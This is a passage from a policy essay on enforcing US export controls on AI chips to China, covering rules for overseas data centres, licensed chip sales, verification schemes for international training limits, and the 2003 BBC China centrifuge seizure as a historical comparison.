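The seller must ask the data centre how it checks its own customers, and the data centre must find out whether anyone in Macau or a D:5 country directly or indirectly owns or controls those customers. The seller must keep this information and be able to give it to BIS. If the data centre refuses or can't answer, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a forbidden use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. If the sale needs no licence at first, the seller must warn the buyer that a later change of use could require one, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

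Lin (2026) reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that, under BIS guidance, data centres that already exceeded the limit must get licences by 17 February 2027 to continue. Those that don't may "face future export restrictions". BIS could then cut off their supply of next-generation chips, but this threat has less effect on an operator that already has all the hardware it wants.

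An investigator would have contracts, ownership records, invoices and logs showing how many chips each customer used and for how long. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, 2024) argues that providers can use such records to identify many large training runs without reading a customer's data. These records are better evidence than a count of crates, because a company cannot use 100,000 chips for three months without leaving records of power, payment and network traffic. But the data centre holds most of them, and it may be reluctant to share them because it earns money from the tenant.

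Intermediaries are harder to deal with. The controls cover indirect access, and Jones Day says they also cover computing power used to train models for Chinese companies. But suppose a Singapore start-up with local owners rents 5,000 chips, trains a model and later gives a copy to a company in Shenzhen. The data centre's operator would have dealt only with a Singaporean customer, and the start-up could send the model file within hours without a customs inspection.

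BIS also exempts data centres that serve these companies only for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content, if the exporter reports the arrangement. DayOne, which runs the two largest Johor sites, gets 69 percent of its revenue from a company with a short-video platform, which ChinaTalk thinks is probably ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. The chips that choose videos can also train language models. To tell which the chips are being used for, BIS would need to see the software or at least detailed usage records, and it depends on DayOne and its customer for both.

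Data centres in the United States fall outside the rule because their chips have not left the country. A Chinese company could therefore rent computing power in Virginia, though ChinaTalk expects BIS to address this.

### Whether the rule would survive in court

BIS may lack the authority to regulate chip rentals. On 12 January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). BIS had supported the bill, apparently because it thought it needed that power. The bill had not become law when BIS issued its rule, and WilmerHale concludes that it is unclear whether existing law supports every part of the rule. BIS has clearer authority to refuse a license for a physical shipment of servers than to require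 a Malaysian operator to get permission before serving a customer with chips the operator already owns.

BIS also says that some earlier rentals were already illegal. It reads a 2023 control on chips "for an entity" based in China as covering data centres where such a company used more than half the computing power. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past arrangements contestable. Prosecutors would have trouble bringing criminal cases based on these claims, because an operator accused of a wilful violation could show the jury BIS's earlier advice.

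The rule may be working anyway. Bloomberg found spare computing capacity in Asia after the rule took effect, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Lin cites a Reuters report that the Chinese company Zhipu was behind schedule with its next model, GLM-5.5, and that a source expected the restrictions to delay it into 2027 or later. Someone familiar with Moonshot said the gap between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all overseas computing power. These accounts are anonymous, and the companies might want an excuse for late products. Still, a few large companies that rent out computing power and have American suppliers are easier to influence than hundreds of small traders.

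Much depends on the licences BIS grants. AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that Nscale, a British company, has about $3 billion of leasing deals with Chinese customers, including one that would give Tencent the use of 6,000 GB300 chips in Indonesia. At 54,000 TPP each, those chips would be 27 times the threshold. ChinaTalk estimates that each additional ten percentage points of rented computing power the rule stops would delay China's most advanced computing capacity by a little over a month by the end of 2028.

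### Chips that China buys legally or makes itself

American officials have approved far more chips for China than they have seized. Between December 2025 and May 2026, BIS approved the sale of nearly 900,000 chips, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that companies had asked to sell there, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The approvals include 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). The Pentagon says all four companies have military backing.

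The approved chips were Nvidia's H200 and AMD's similar MI325X. If the two companies had delivered them all, China would have received about a thousand times as many chips as agents stopped in the published American cases, and a third more than Epoch AI's median estimate of the number smuggled in two years.

Few of the approved chips seem to have arrived. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, a Commerce official, told the committee in July that shipments had begun but were very few. Nvidia has since stopped shipping H200s to China. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026) reports that the disclosed records mark orders from Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and DiDi as "not shipped". But Washington could revive this trade by policy, and customs officers and prosecutors could not object to licensed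 sales.

Action against smugglers also cannot stop China from using chips it makes itself. The Institute for Progress forecasts that China's computing power will grow from 4.6 million H100-equivalents to 8.8 million in 2027, with US-designed chips making up about 65 percent, according to ServerNews, citing the South China Morning Post. The remaining 35 percent would be about 3.1 million H100-equivalents, nearly 20 times the number in the Grok 4 row of the table. If the forecast is right and Chinese companies can link enough of their own chips into large clusters, China could train very large models even if enforcement ended all smuggling, renting and licensed sales.

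The United States can slow Chinese production by restricting the machines and memory it needs. It can also stop Chinese companies from having their designs made abroad. The November 2026 rule removes some of the ways a foreign factory could clear an advanced chip for a Chinese designer without a licence. Within weeks, and without a seizure or an arrest, TSMC and Samsung had both begun to pause shipments to Chinese customers, including ByteDance and Baidu, according to a *Financial Times* report recounted by ChinaTalk.

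The value of a hardware advantage is less clear. The United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, but the best Chinese models match American ones from about six and a half months earlier, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* (2026). Chinese developers can study published methods, and American companies accuse some of distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a better one. Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3's gains. A few extra months' lead might matter a good deal to a military planner, but it would not keep a dangerous capability out of China for long.

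### Proposals for an agreed limit

An agreement that included China would have to cover every large cluster, whoever made the chips. Shavit (2023), in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, describes how inspectors might check what those clusters do. Chips would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they were working on. The developer would record each training run, and inspectors would test whether the fingerprints matched the record. Governments, with help from customs, would also follow chips from the factory so that nobody could build up a large stock outside the system.

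Wasil, Reed, Miller and Barnett (2024), in *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements*, review ten ways to find a secret data centre or training run. A government could use some of these methods, such as satellite images, analysis of customs data and financial intelligence, without the suspect country's help. It would need that country's consent to inspect data centres and chip factories. Other methods, including location tracking, require rules about the chips themselves.

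MIRI's proposal is the most detailed and the strictest. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would have the United States and China lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitors those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Members would move any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, about two ordinary servers, into facilities that inspectors could monitor. They would also track new chips from the factory.

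The existing methods would do different work under such an agreement.

| Method | Keeping chips from China | Enforcing an agreed training limit |
|---|---|---|
| Seizure at a border | Stops a load before it leaves a transit country | Stops chips on their way to a secret site |
| Prosecution | Punishes sellers and helpers within a court's reach | Works if members make secret clusters a crime at home |
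| Blacklists | Cut a company off from American goods | Need joint action if other members make chips |
| Location checks | Reveal a chip that replies from near Hong Kong | Show that a chip is in a declared building, but not what it computes |
| Data-centre inspections | Need the host country's consent | Must include sites in the United States and China |

Inspectors would also have to balance the books:

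chips unaccounted for = chips made − chips in declared sites − chips proven destroyed.

If the world makes 31 million H100-equivalents a year, a 0.1 percent error in the count would leave 31,000 unaccounted for, enough to repeat the GPT-4 training run in about 19 days. Chips also fail. At the 0.45 percent annual rate that Avellar and Grunewald cite for one fleet, a world stock of 44 million would produce about 200,000 failed chips a year, and someone would have to check that they no longer worked.

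The first difficulty would be existing stocks of chips. Smuggled chips in China have no reliable paperwork, and the Chinese government may not know who holds them. The government could offer amnesty to owners who declare their chips, which would probably persuade the large companies but not every owner.

### The argument over hardware limits

Supporters of an agreement can point out that it would free transit countries from choosing between Washington and Beijing. If both governments asked them to stop untracked chips, these countries would gain little by refusing, and Chinese customs could search for incoming servers.

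Hooker (2024), in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues against relying on the number of operations, because the link between computing power and risk is uncertain and keeps changing. Better methods allow a smaller run to produce an equally capable model. Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. After *t* months, the operations needed would be

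initial operations × 2^(−*t*/8).

At that pace, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today would take about 1.25 × 10²⁴ in two years. Regulators would have to keep lowering the limit, and each reduction would bring it closer to a number of chips that fits in one truck. To prevent this, MIRI's draft would also restrict research that makes training more efficient, but policing research is much more intrusive than inspecting cargo.

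Developers can also spread training over several places. In 2024 the American start-up Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on up to 112 H100s across three continents. That run took about 6 × 10²² operations, well below the level MIRI would ban but within the range it would monitor. Slow connections make such training less efficient at larger scales, so it isn't yet an easy way to build a frontier model in secret.

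Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues (2025) are more hopeful in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They conclude that governments could eventually check large-scale training through six largely independent approaches, including security features in chips, separate monitoring devices and protection for whistleblowers, but that many of the technologies don't yet exist or lack serious testing. Their study concerns the use of thousands of chips, where the case for hardware limits is much stronger. Someone cheating with 160,000 chips would have to hide a power supply fit for a small city, rather than the 41 servers needed for 325 chips. An agreement confined to the largest training runs would be far easier for customs and inspectors to enforce, although it would permit all smaller runs.

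### The centrifuge parts on the *BBC China*

In October 2003, governments stopped a shipment of parts that Libya was secretly buying for a weapons programme. The parts were for gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium, and the German-owned ship *BBC China* was carrying them from Dubai to Libya. A factory in Malaysia had made them for a smuggling network run by Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani nuclear scientist. American and British intelligence services had been watching the network. At the German government's request, the owner sent the ship to the Italian port of Taranto, where officers removed five containers labelled in the shipping papers as used machine parts.

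The operation avoided a legal fight because the ship's owner cooperated and Italy had authority over the ship while it was in an Italian port. Otherwise the governments would have needed consent from Antigua and Barbuda, where the ship was registered. Ten months earlier, Spanish forces had boarded the *So San*, a ship taking North Korean missiles to Yemen, but the United States let the cargo go because it could find no legal ground to keep it.

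In December 2003 Libya announced that it was giving up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. American officials credited the seizure, and it probably helped by showing Libya how much the Americans and British knew. But Libya had started secret talks with them in March 2003, and it had wanted relief from sanctions for years. The officers at Taranto also missed a container, which reached Libya in March 2004 and which Libya reported because it was cooperating by then.

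Courts reached only part of the network. In 2008, a German court sentenced one supplier, Gotthard Lerch, to five and a half years in prison. Malaysia held Buhary Syed Abu Tahir, who had arranged the Malaysian production, for about four years without trial. Three Swiss engineers from one family avoided further prison time in a 2012 settlement, after the Swiss government destroyed many of the documents in their case. Pakistan's president pardoned Khan in 2004, and Pakistan never let American investigators question him.

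The case shows that several governments can stop a cargo quickly when they have precise intelligence and a cooperative shipowner. AI servers are harder to stop because thousands of data centres have good reason to order them, whereas centrifuge parts have so few lawful buyers that finding them was itself evidence of a weapons programme. Libya also needed complete sets of parts for thousands of centrifuges and lacked the fast-spinning rotors, so a seizure could hold up everything already delivered. A server works once plugged in, so the 74 that reached China were useful even though the other 56 stayed in Taiwan.

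### When a state breaks the limit

A government that violates the limits commands the customs officers and police who would otherwise enforce them. It can bring chips in under military guard or make them domestically. Foreign prosecutors could charge a state-owned company. In *Turkiye Halk Bankasi v. United States* (2023), the Supreme Court held that the main American law on foreign states' immunity does not protect a Turkish state-owned bank from criminal charges, though it left open whether older common-law rules might. But charging a Chinese state company would not close a data centre in China, and officials who approved the project could avoid arrest by staying in the country.

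The United Nations Security Council can order sanctions and authorise force, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions. Members of an agreement would therefore have to respond themselves. They could stop selling chips to the violator, which would hurt a country such as Malaysia much more than one that makes its own. MIRI's draft also allows escalating measures, up to force against an unmonitored facility. Carrying out that threat against another nuclear power would be dangerous for a nuclear power, so the other side may not believe it.

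The United States and China would more likely hold each other to a limit by threatening to resume training if the other cheated. For that to work, each would need evidence of cheating early enough to respond. A 90-day training run would finish before a typical extradition request reaches a judge, and months before most export cases come to trial. Customs records, bank payments and informants could give the first warning of a secret site, but satellites and inspectors would have to confirm it while the run was still going.

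Courts could do more about private violators. If Singapore made unregistered clusters a crime and a company there built one in secret, Singapore could arrest the managers, seize the chips and use the company's records as evidence. China would have to do the same to the dealers in Shenzhen who now openly sell smuggled servers. But a government that wanted its own secret supply would have a reason to leave a few dealers alone, much as Pakistan protected the nuclear smuggler A. Q. Khan.

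American policy isn't settled either. In *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), Rhodium Group compares strictly enforcing the controls with trading them for Chinese concessions, and considers a path between the two more likely. A government that bargains over its own controls would find it hard to persuade others to accept permanent inspectors. MIRI acknowledges that the political will for its agreement does not yet exist.
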